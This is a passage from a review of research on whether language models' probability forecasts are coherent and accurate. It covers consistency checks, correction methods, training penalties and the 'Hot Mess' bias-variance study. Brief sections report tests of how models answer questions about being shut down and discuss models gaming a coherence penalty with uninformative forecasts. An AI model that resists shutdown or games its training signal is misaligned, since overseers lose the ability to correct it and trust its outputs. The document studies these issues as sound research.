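The gaps for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 average less than two percentage points. A gap of 0.37 is about nine percentage points near even odds. The average gaps are based on only 90 comparisons and the other two columns on only 83, so much of the ranking is uncertain. The top two models are statistically indistinguishable from each other, as are Gemini, GLM and Haiku. DeepSeek is statistically distinguishable only from Haiku.

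Gemini and GLM have the same average gap but seem to need different remedies. Most of GLM's gap comes from noise, which averaging several answers would reduce. Gemini's judgments conflict even after averaging over three wordings. DeepSeek was almost exact on most questions and far off on a few. One error involved a table of batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly or quickly. Potash asked what share would keep their capacity if all were charged slowly. DeepSeek answered 67%, which is the share that kept their capacity among the batteries technicians had actually charged slowly, although its answers to the other queries implied the correct 60.5%.

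The models did well on the synthetic puzzles when the prompt gave every number, with no model's average gap exceeding 0.06. The hardest questions involved claims with several linked parts, supported by sources whose reliability the prompt described only in words. On these, the average gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Verbal descriptions alone don't explain the difficulty, because six of the seven models had gaps of 0.11 or less on fault diagnoses that also gave the probabilities in words.

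The amount of reasoning didn't predict coherence. The two most coherent models wrote about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek wrote about 16,900. The models also erred in different directions. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its other answers implied, and Gemini's tended to be lower. This is some evidence against Zhu and Griffiths' suggestion that human-like deviations are inherent in models trained to predict the next token. If they were, we might expect the newer models to err in the same direction. But the two studies tested different rules. Zhu and Griffiths also told their models to reply with only a number, so later training or reasoning may have hidden a shared tendency in the newer models.

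### Separate questions and shared conversations

On simple checks, Potash's models look far more coherent than o1-mini did. For every model, the median deviation from a total of 1 was at most two percentage points, even though each question went to a separate session. Newer training may explain part of the gap, but the questions also differ. Potash's prompts contain all the evidence, so two sessions can reach matching answers by doing the same calculation. A question about an election or a film doesn't give a model such definite information to calculate from, so each session has to form its own estimate.

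Filbry and colleagues tested this second kind of question both in separate chats and within one conversation. They built 30 scenarios from questions about future events, such as whether a Spider-Man film would reach 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Ten scenarios tested whether probabilities summed correctly, ten whether an event was rated no more probable than one it implied, and ten whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability. When each question was asked in a separate chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B failed more than half of the scenarios on almost every rule. Within one conversation, Gemini failed three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma failed one.

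With so few scenarios, Gemma's true failure rate within one conversation could be as high as 17%. The failure rates in separate chats may also overstate the problem, because any Dutch book counted as a failure, however small the profit. These two limitations are not enough to explain the large difference between the two settings. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules but have no common set of beliefs to apply them to across separate chats.

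Andrews and Sarkar got a similar result with GPT-OSS-120B. When they asked about all 14 events in one prompt, incoherence almost disappeared, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped. Pairing less closely related events made the model's answers less coherent, so the benefit seems to come from the logical connection between the events, not just from answering several questions at once.

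The way the questions were asked probably also explains the most favourable verdict on model coherence. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) evaluates models on Prophet Arena, a benchmark based on the prediction market Kalshi. Each event contains several propositions, such as "the Boston Celtics will win the championship" and the equivalent for other teams, and a model gives a probability for each. Yang and colleagues report that most models correctly handle propositions that exclude or imply one another, and call this ability "largely mature".

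The propositions belong to one event and share the same background information, so a model may well see them together. That information includes current market prices. Traders can profit from incoherent prices, and their trades make the prices more coherent, so a model can produce fairly coherent forecasts by staying close to the market.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that models are less coherent when the questions are asked separately. They asked five models for the probability of "yes" and, in another query, the probability of "no", then averaged the first with 1 minus the second. This improved calibration in four of the five models. It would have changed nothing if the two probabilities had always summed to 1, so those four models must have given at least some pairs that didn't.

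The more relevant test depends on how the model is used. Someone who wants a full set of election forecasts can ask for all of them in one prompt. Andrews and Sarkar chose separate sessions because different users ask a deployed model related questions without shared context. Two people who ask about opposite sides of the same event may both get a probability of 60%. Andrews and Sarkar also stress that their measure describes a model's answers, which may not correspond to beliefs in any deeper sense.

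### Size, generation and post-training

Four pairs of models from the same developers allow a rough comparison:

| Smaller or older model | Larger or newer model | Test | More coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Sums that should equal zero | Llama 2 70B |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Sums that should equal zero | GPT-4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Stock returns | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Total probability | Claude Opus 5.5 |

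All four comparisons favour the larger or newer model. The Llama and GPT-OSS pairs are the best evidence about size, because their developers published the parameter counts and released each pair as one family. But two sizes can't show the shape of a trend, and none of these studies provides a clean scaling curve for forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which would give three points on such a curve, but their main analysis relates consistency to forecasting accuracy rather than to model size.

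None of the studies compares a base model with its post-trained version either. A difference is plausible because post-training that rewards correct answers can push probabilities towards 0 and 100%. Suppose a model's coherent credences in three election candidates are 50%, 30% and 20%, and post-training doubles the log odds of each. The credences become 50%, 16% and 6%, which sum to only 71%. A test of the complement rule would miss this incoherence, because doubling the log odds of an event and of its complement leaves their total at 100%. An experiment would therefore need questions with three or more possible outcomes. Researchers could read both versions' credences from token probabilities, since a base model may not reply to a question with a number.

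The clearest measurements of how coherence changes with strength come from chess. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board does not change the game. Yet Leela's ratings of equivalent positions differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of 200,000 cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but its estimate fell to 0% after Black played the engine's recommended move.

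When the engine searched eight times as many positions before each rating, the number of such failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the check and the size of the discrepancy. The decline was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. If that trend continued, reducing failures a hundredfold would take about 160 to 6,000 times as much search. The experiment varied the computation spent on each answer, not the size of the network, and it used a chess engine, which differs from a language model in many other ways. But it does show that a system can be far better than people at a task and still contradict itself in ways a beginner could spot.

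Fluri and colleagues also found up to nine times as many of the engine's contradictions when they used an algorithm that looked for them as when they searched at random. Failure rates on ordinary test questions may likewise understate how many contradictions a deliberate search could find in a language model's forecasts.

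## Does making forecasts coherent make them more accurate?

More coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate, but adjusting a model's forecasts to make them coherent usually improves accuracy only a little, and sometimes reduces it. An incoherent set of forecasts must contain an error, but identifying which forecast is wrong takes evidence about the events, not just the laws of probability.

### Correlations across models

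Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters' arbitrage scores on each consistency check with their Brier scores on resolved questions. They used at most 14 forecasters, built from 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and left out any that did worse than always answering 50%. In the table, a positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
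|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditioning with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Complement | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditioning check may predict accuracy best because a forecaster can't pass it by answering 50% to everything, which would pass most of the other checks. But with so few forecasters, each correlation is imprecise, and one of −0.36 could easily arise by chance.

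Even the high correlations may show only that stronger models are both more accurate and more coherent. A model that knows more about politics and makes fewer arithmetic mistakes will have a lower Brier score and smaller violations, even if neither causes the other. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this, and for comparison they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU exam questions. These correlations were 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news articles, a little below the figures for all ten checks. Coherence may therefore carry some information about forecasting accuracy that general ability does not. But the differences are small, and MMLU is a rough measure of ability.

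Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across their 15 models. But some of the models may have trained on data from after the dates they had to forecast, and a model that had memorized a stock's return would be both accurate and coherent. The accuracy ranking is also uncertain, because the Brier scores all lie between 0.197 and 0.216 and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differ significantly.

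### Correlations within a model

Potash compared answers from the same model, which removes differences in ability between models. The questions had known exact probabilities, and Potash measured the gap between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other judgments. In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. When the gap exceeded 0.5 in log odds, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1.

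Part of this relationship is a matter of arithmetic. Let $x$ be the log odds of the direct answer, $d$ the log odds of the implied answer, and $t$ the true log odds. Then

$$|x - d| \le |x - t| + |d - t|.$$

If a model says 40% directly but its other judgments imply 60%, the two estimates differ by 0.81 in log odds, so at least one is off by 0.4 or more. If the two estimates had independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, the rank correlation between the size of the gap and the size of the direct answer's error would already be about 0.37. The measured correlations are all higher than this, but the lowest is only slightly higher.

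A large gap between direct and implied answers is still a useful warning, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. Where the gap exceeded 0.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers had an average error of 1.68, compared with 1.25 for its implied answers. DeepSeek V4-Pro's direct answers were more accurate than its implied ones, with average errors of 0.75 and 1.09. Always using the implied answer in these cases would therefore reduce Gemini's average error but increase DeepSeek's. Models with similar coherence can also differ in accuracy. Gemini and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but their direct answers had average errors of 0.73 and 0.41, respectively.

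### What a coherent correction guarantees

The simplest way to repair incoherent forecasts is projection, which replaces them with the nearest coherent set. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model forecasts a 40% chance that a candidate wins an election by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance that the candidate wins by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so it can't be more probable. Projection moves both forecasts to 45%.

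Suppose the true probabilities are 40% and 30%. The first forecast was correct, but projection makes it wrong by 5 percentage points while reducing the second forecast's error from 20 points to 15. If the true probabilities are instead 50% and 40%, projection improves both forecasts. We can't tell which case applies from the original forecasts alone.

Over both questions together, though, projection always helps. The table gives the sum of the two squared errors for every possible result.

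| Result | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Wins by at least 5% | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Wins by less than 1%, or loses | 0.410 | 0.405 |

This holds for any incoherent set. If $p_i$ are the original forecasts, $\hat p_i$ the nearest coherent ones and $y_i$ the outcomes, then

$$\sum_i (\hat p_i - y_i)^2 \;\le\; \sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 - \sum_i (p_i - \hat p_i)^2.$$

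Coherent forecasts form a convex shape (one without dents or holes) whose corners are the possible outcomes. Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point on that shape brings it closer to every corner, so it becomes more accurate whichever outcome occurs. The gain is at least the squared distance moved, which is 0.005 in the election example.

The gain in accuracy is often small. For Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent of Andrews and Sarkar's models, the inequality guarantees that projection would lower the average Brier score by about 0.003. This is about a seventh of the spread between the most and least accurate models, so some of the correlation they found between coherence and accuracy also follows mathematically from the inequality. The guarantee covers only the total score across questions, so a user who cares about one question may get a worse answer.

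### Betting related forecasts against each other

Paleka and colleagues tested a correction of this kind, called ArbitrageForecaster, on GPT-4o mini. Given a question, ArbitrageForecaster generates related questions and asks the model for a separate forecast on each. It then finds the coherent prices at which a trader would make the largest guaranteed profit against those forecasts, and returns the new price for the original question. For an event and its complement, this price is the log-odds average of the direct forecast and the one implied by the complement. Because the trader's profit is guaranteed, the total log loss over the related questions must fall. That guarantee doesn't cover any single forecast, however, and ArbitrageForecaster returns only one.

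Correcting a forecaster doesn't automatically make it coherent. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it, and 70% to a rewording of the rewording. Correcting the first forecast with the second gives about 55%, and correcting the second with the third gives about 65%, so the corrected forecasts still disagree. The researchers therefore applied some corrections repeatedly, each time to the output of the previous round. Four rounds with all ten checks would have cost about $2,500 per question, so they tried only three checks. The table shows results on the questions from news articles, and lower scores are better throughout.

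| Check used for the correction | Score on that check, before and after four rounds | Conditioning score after four rounds | Brier score after one round | Brier score after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.062 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Complement | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.204 | 0.201 |
| Rewording | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Complement, then rewording | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.188 | 0.202 |
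| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.172 | 0.173 |

Every correction improved the forecasts' results on the check it used. The complement correction nearly eliminated violations of the complement rule, but it doubled the average conditioning score and made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting with expected evidence improved the average score on all ten checks and lowered the Brier score by about 7%. Paleka and colleagues call these runs preliminary and conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy or results on checks it doesn't use.

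The two corrections that helped may have worked by averaging out random variation between answers. The complement correction also averages two estimates, so its failure suggests that GPT-4o mini forecasts less well when a question asks whether something will not happen. GPT-5.1 shows this weakness in Yuan and colleagues' data, with a worse Brier score on the complements (0.176) than on the original questions (0.152). If a model is worse at one form of a question, an equal-weight average of its two answers can be less accurate than the better answer alone.

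### Reconciling the evidence behind the forecasts

Yuan and colleagues argue that a correction should use the reasoning behind each forecast, since this can show which one rests on better evidence. Their method has three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes related questions for each original question: its complement, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. With the original, a group contains about seven questions on average.
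2. GPT-5.1 searches the web and forecasts each question separately, giving a probability and its reasons.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions, probabilities and reasons in a group and gives a revised probability for each question.

The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on a loss with three parts of about equal weight: the Brier score on the original questions, a penalty for incoherence, and a penalty for moving far from GPT-5.1's forecasts. They tested it on 1,587 later questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and datasets such as economic statistics. The Brier score fell 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and coherence violations fell 82–90%, depending on the rule.

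They also tested simpler methods and versions of their own method with one part removed. The table gives the change relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. The last column covers the rules that require probabilities to sum to one.

| Method | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained without the incoherence penalty | −9.7% | −52% |
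| Ten forecasts of the same question in place of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 in place of the fine-tuned model | −5.8% | −18% |
| Trained without seeing the reasons | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make the probabilities coherent without seeing the reasons | +4.0% | −100% |

Coherence explains little of the gain in accuracy. Removing the incoherence penalty, or replacing the related questions with repeated forecasts of the same question, did not significantly change the Brier score. Removing the reasons eliminated most of the gain, although the forecasts remained almost as coherent. The two methods that made the forecasts perfectly coherent were much less accurate than the full method, and one was less accurate than no correction. The full method was more accurate than a simple average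 of ten forecasts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Like the ArbitrageForecaster result, the new one suggests that coherence alone adds little accuracy. It also shows that a system can become much more coherent without becoming less accurate, which matters to anyone who has to base several decisions on related forecasts. Making the forecasts more coherent did improve accuracy on the complement questions, where the forecasts had been weakest. The Brier score on those questions fell by 20%, to 0.141, close to the score on the original questions.

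The fine-tuned model always received several forecasts, either of related questions or of the same question, so its gain could come from learning GPT-5.1's recurring errors, from combining evidence, or from both. A model trained on outcomes but given only one forecast and its reasons would show how much each contributes, but this comparison is missing.

### Training for coherence

Another approach is to train the forecaster itself to be coherent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book as a training penalty, which requires no outcomes or human ratings. Andrews also suggests describing the same events in several ways and counting answers that change with the wording as violations. A second model would look for problems that the first is likely to fail. Andrews reports no training experiment. Andrews and Sarkar also recommend the penalty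 as a training reward but haven't tested it.

According to Andrews' summary, some training methods have made language models more coherent. Betz and Richardson (2023) took models trained on synthetic data and trained them further on their own output. Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to reduce violations of the martingale property. Andrews doesn't say whether these methods also improved accuracy.

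There is better evidence that training for accuracy improves coherence. Andrews reports that violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark fell after Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasting questions, even though the training didn't target those violations. The version of Yuan and colleagues' model without an incoherence penalty also roughly halved the violations. This makes sense because true probabilities are coherent, so forecasts close enough to them can't be very incoherent. But many coherent forecasts are far from the truth, so coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy.

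A model could therefore learn to satisfy a coherence penalty without learning anything about the world. Take an election with four candidates, in which the favourite has an 80% chance and the other three are equally likely to win. One forecaster gives the favourite 80% and each of the others 10%. These add up to 110%, so a bettor can secure a profit of 0.025 per unit staked. Another forecaster knows nothing and gives each candidate 25%, which is coherent. Training on the penalty alone would favour the second forecaster, even though the first is more accurate, with an expected Brier score of about 0.09 compared with 0.19.

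The ignorant forecaster would remain coherent if asked about more combinations of candidates, giving 50% to any two and 75% to any three. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could exploit coherence scores in this way, and suggest training against an adversary that searches for checks the model will fail. An adversary could catch a model that had only memorised a few rules, but not one that applied the same uninformative distribution consistently. Andrews therefore recommends the penalty only as a supplement to other training signals. Yuan and colleagues' loss already combines the two, since its Brier term penalises wrong forecasts even when they are coherent.

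## Does longer reasoning make a model's judgments more consistent?

Reasoning usually makes a model's answers more consistent on questions it can work out step by step, such as calculations. On questions of judgment, it often pushes the model further towards its initial opinion. Errors also tend to vary more from run to run when the reasoning is long, but hard questions may cause both the longer reasoning and the variation.

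### Bias and variance over repeated runs

A model that gets a question wrong may give the same wrong answer in every run or a different answer each time. *The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), measures how much of a model's error is of each kind. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing an unintended goal or by behaving erratically.

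The split is easiest to see in a programming task. Let $y_r$ be 1 if the code from run $r$ passes a test and 0 if it fails, and let $\bar y$ be the pass rate over $R$ runs. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r (1-y_r)^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-\bar y)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r (y_r-\bar y)^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model repeats every error in every run and approaches 1 if nearly all the error comes from variation between runs. It does not measure whether a model obeys the probability axioms, since a model could violate them in the same way every time.

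Total error can fall while this share rises:

| Model | Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| Larger | 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

The larger model fails a quarter as often as the smaller one and its variance is no higher, but its error-incoherence is four times as high. For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. Over many tests, it also depends on how the failures are spread, so a model that always passes the same 80% of the tests and always fails the rest has an error-incoherence of zero.

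For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of this formula based on log loss. A version based on the Brier score gave similar results.

### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were science questions (GPQA), exam questions (MMLU), real software problems (SWE-bench) and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being shut down. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. On the multiple-choice exams, the team also varied the solved examples in the prompt.

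In every setting, error-incoherence was higher for groups of questions that a model reasoned about for longer. On the software problems, it rose with the number of actions the model took. For Qwen3, the increase with length on GPQA was nearly identical at every model size. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every run.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so the team also compared runs of the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones but similar accuracy.

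Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers lowered error-incoherence much more. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same.

### Easy questions, hard questions and model size

To test the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped exam questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate in every group. Their errors were also more consistent on the easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose as model size increased, though this trend was noisy.

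The difference came from variance, which fell much more slowly with model size on the hardest questions than on the easy ones. Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups. Gemma 3 showed the same general pattern, but Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Across the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

Language models differ both in what they have learned to aim for and in how reliably they pursue it, so Hägele and colleagues added an experiment with a single known goal. They trained transformers with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, following its own predictions. Larger models finished closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank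 much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

This result is only partly comparable with the others because its variance has a different source. In the language-model tests, the variance came from repeated attempts at one question. Here, the models always chose their most probable token, so repeating a run from the same starting point would have given the same result, and the variance must come from differences between starting points.

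### Does a rising share matter?

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that error-incoherence is a poor guide to danger. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent although it almost never fails, and a rock would count as extremely coherent. RobertM also argues that in most of the comparisons by size, errors become more consistent or stay the same as models grow. In Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. RobertM adds that the small imitation optimisers miss the target because they lack ability, so their failures are no evidence about systems that competently pursue a wrong goal.

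In the discussion below the post, one member of the research team agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Another defended the measure because it describes the kind of error that remains, not the amount. This member argued that developers already work hard to reduce total error but don't try to control how it divides into bias and variance. If a capable model does go wrong, the member added, it is safer for separate runs to go wrong in different ways than for all of them to pursue the same unintended goal.

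The reply also describes the relationship between incoherence and model size as complex, and the team's revised summary of the research calls it inconsistent. "Inconsistent" is fairer than the paper's statement that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". The summary names the link between incoherence and long tasks as the most robust finding.

Someone who has to rely on a single answer should look at total error, which fell as models got larger. Error-incoherence matters more to someone who can ask several times, because averaging the answers removes variance but not bias. Measuring it also requires a well-defined right answer. Another commenter points out that the best strategy in some games is to randomise, so a perfect player could look erratic.

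*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about length but argues that error-incoherence lumps together at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

### Length or difficulty?

Making more mistakes doesn't necessarily raise a model's error-incoherence. In the table above, the model that fails more often has the lower error-incoherence. This counts against the argument, made by one commenter on RobertM's post, that the link with length is trivial because harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are a form of variance. For error-incoherence to rise on harder questions, the errors must also be spread differently. Probably the model makes its few errors on easy questions in every run, while on hard questions it is right in some runs and wrong in others.

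*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a better objection, which applies even to runs of the same question. A long argument can plausibly support more of the options than a short one, which may support only one or two. Longer runs would then end in more varied answers because of the question, whatever model was answering it.

Alternatively, a run may be long because the model has reached conflicting results and keeps checking them, in which case the length would be a sign of the model's uncertainty. In the experiment with reasoning budgets, giving models more room to reason did not generally make their errors less consistent, which fits this explanation better than the idea that length itself causes variation. A stronger test would stop the same chains of reasoning at different points and compare the answers.

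### Wrong answers that agree

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in the same Qwen3 models. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. For problems with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi computed the chance that two of the wrong answers match:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

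where $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is how many of them give answer $a$. If four of five wrong answers are the same, $C$ is $12/20 = 0.6$.

| Problems | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| Competition mathematics (AMC) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
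| Science, four options (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| Exams, ten options (MMLU-Pro) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers to the same problem agreed with each other more often with reasoning than without it. Some of the individual differences could be due to chance, but the pattern is clear. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the wrong answers in the two modes came from partly different problems. When Althoubi compared only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, agreement was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems.

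Althoubi and Hägele and colleagues varied different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Althoubi turned reasoning on or off, while Hägele and colleagues found the strongest effect in the natural variation in reasoning length once reasoning was on. Pushing a model past its normal stopping point may have a different effect again. Althoubi cites work by Ghosal and colleagues (2025) in which doing so made answers more varied and less accurate.

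People often sample several answers and take the most common one, assuming that mistakes will vary. Greater consistency is a drawback here if reasoning leads to the same mistake each time, because voting can't correct it. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. In the mathematics test, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, both in models with reasoning and in those without.

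### Predicting the change from the first opinion

A model's judgments can also be consistent because its reasoning changes them too little. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change. A Bayesian's starting belief shouldn't predict the change, which is the same martingale property that researchers have tested with coin flips.

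GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and estimated how strongly the text supported a claim at each stage. The researchers then fitted a line to the changes:

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + M\, b_{\text{before}} + \text{random variation}.$$

The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score. If $M$ is 0.1, reasoning will on average widen the gap between a belief that starts at 80% and one that starts at 30% from 50 to 55 percentage points. A positive score means that reasoning tends to push high and low beliefs further apart, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

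The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three kinds of instructions and three kinds of question. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The averages below are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect could accumulate over a long answer.

| Questions | Average score with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of future events | 0.037 |
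| Contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 |
| Whether a conference should accept a paper | 0.086 |

Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. Having two copies of a model debate seemed to help with forecasts, where 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. Debate didn't reliably help on the other questions.

A positive score shows that there is a problem with the starting belief or the later one, but not which. Suppose a model starts at 60% on events that happen 70% of the time and at 40% on events that happen 30% of the time. If reasoning moves these beliefs to 70% and 30%, the score is 1, even though the reasoning has only corrected excessive caution. Random errors in GPT-4o's readings are a less likely explanation for a positive score. If GPT-4o overestimates a starting belief, the later change looks too low,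 which pushes the score down.

In the forecasts, set-ups with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores, even after the researchers allowed for differences between models and prompts. This suggests that entrenchment does some harm, but it is a correlation, and they found no clear link for the decisions about papers. They have not systematically studied models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. DeepSeek R1, the only such model they tested, had the lowest scores on contested opinions but was still entrenched.

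*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) found similar behaviour by using token probabilities to measure how strongly a model favoured an answer before reasoning. When Mistral 7B strongly favoured one answer to a common-sense question, it wrote less, gave fewer reasons against the alternatives and more often ended with the answer it had favoured at the start. Some of this is reasonable, since a confident model should change its answer less often. But reasoning rarely corrected the model when it was confidently wrong.

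### Calculation and judgment

Wan and colleagues also compared accuracy with and without step-by-step reasoning on different kinds of question:

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AQuA) | 21.7% → 34.3% | 29.1% → 48.0% | 24.4% → 52.8% |
| General common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 71.1% → 69.0% | 70.5% → 74.2% | 62.3% → 76.6% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 80.4% → 79.6% | 72.1% → 75.7% | 66.6% → 71.3% |

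Reasoning helped most with mathematics, where each step constrains the next and a first guess has little effect on the final answer. On common-sense questions, the model's reasoning can include only the considerations that favour its first answer. However, OLMo also improved substantially on CommonsenseQA, so large gains weren't limited to mathematics.

*Can Reasoning and Image Description Enhance Yes/No Visual Mathematical Understanding?* (2026) tested four models on linked yes-or-no questions about mathematical images and found that step-by-step prompts made three of them more consistent. The fourth wrote no reasoning despite the instruction. Reasoning also brought newer models close to the exact posterior when the prompt supplied every probability.

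But models don't always calculate when they could. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked Qwen3 models to compare two things on a numerical measure, then checked each choice against the model's own estimates of the two values. A model that recalled both estimates and compared them should be almost perfectly consistent, but reasoning improved consistency by only about 5 to 9 percentage points. In many of the reasoning chains the researchers read, the model seemed to choose first and then produce numbers to justify its choice.

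Extended thinking also helps newer models unevenly on common-sense questions. In *BrainBench* (2026), it raised overall accuracy by 3.3 points in GPT-5.4 and 3.0 in Claude Opus 4.6, but accuracy rose in some categories of question and fell in others. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking was the most consistent model tested relative to its accuracy, so stable answers can accompany long reasoning even outside mathematics.

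The amount of reasoning alone is therefore a poor guide to consistency. It didn't predict which models best obeyed the law of total probability, and reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. To compare calculation and judgment more fairly, researchers could give one model two versions of the same problem, one that states the relevant probabilities and one that leaves the model to estimate them, and vary only how long it can reason on each.

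## Do the trends point toward epistemic efficiency?

The trends point only partly toward epistemic efficiency. The best AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as accurately as expert humans. But a system can match people's accuracy and still make errors that those people could predict, and simple corrections still improve most of the forecasts that researchers have tested.

### A test for predictable errors

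Suppose an observer has a second estimate $q$ of the same probability, such as a market price, and moves the model's forecast $p$ a fraction $w$ of the way towards it. The expected Brier score becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p + w(q-p) - y)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(p-y)^2\bigr] - 2w\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(q-p)(y-p)\bigr] + w^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(q-p)^2\bigr].$$

If the model is efficient relative to this observer, the average of $(q-p)(y-p)$ is zero, and any move towards $q$ worsens the score. If that average is positive, a small enough move towards $q$ improves the score.

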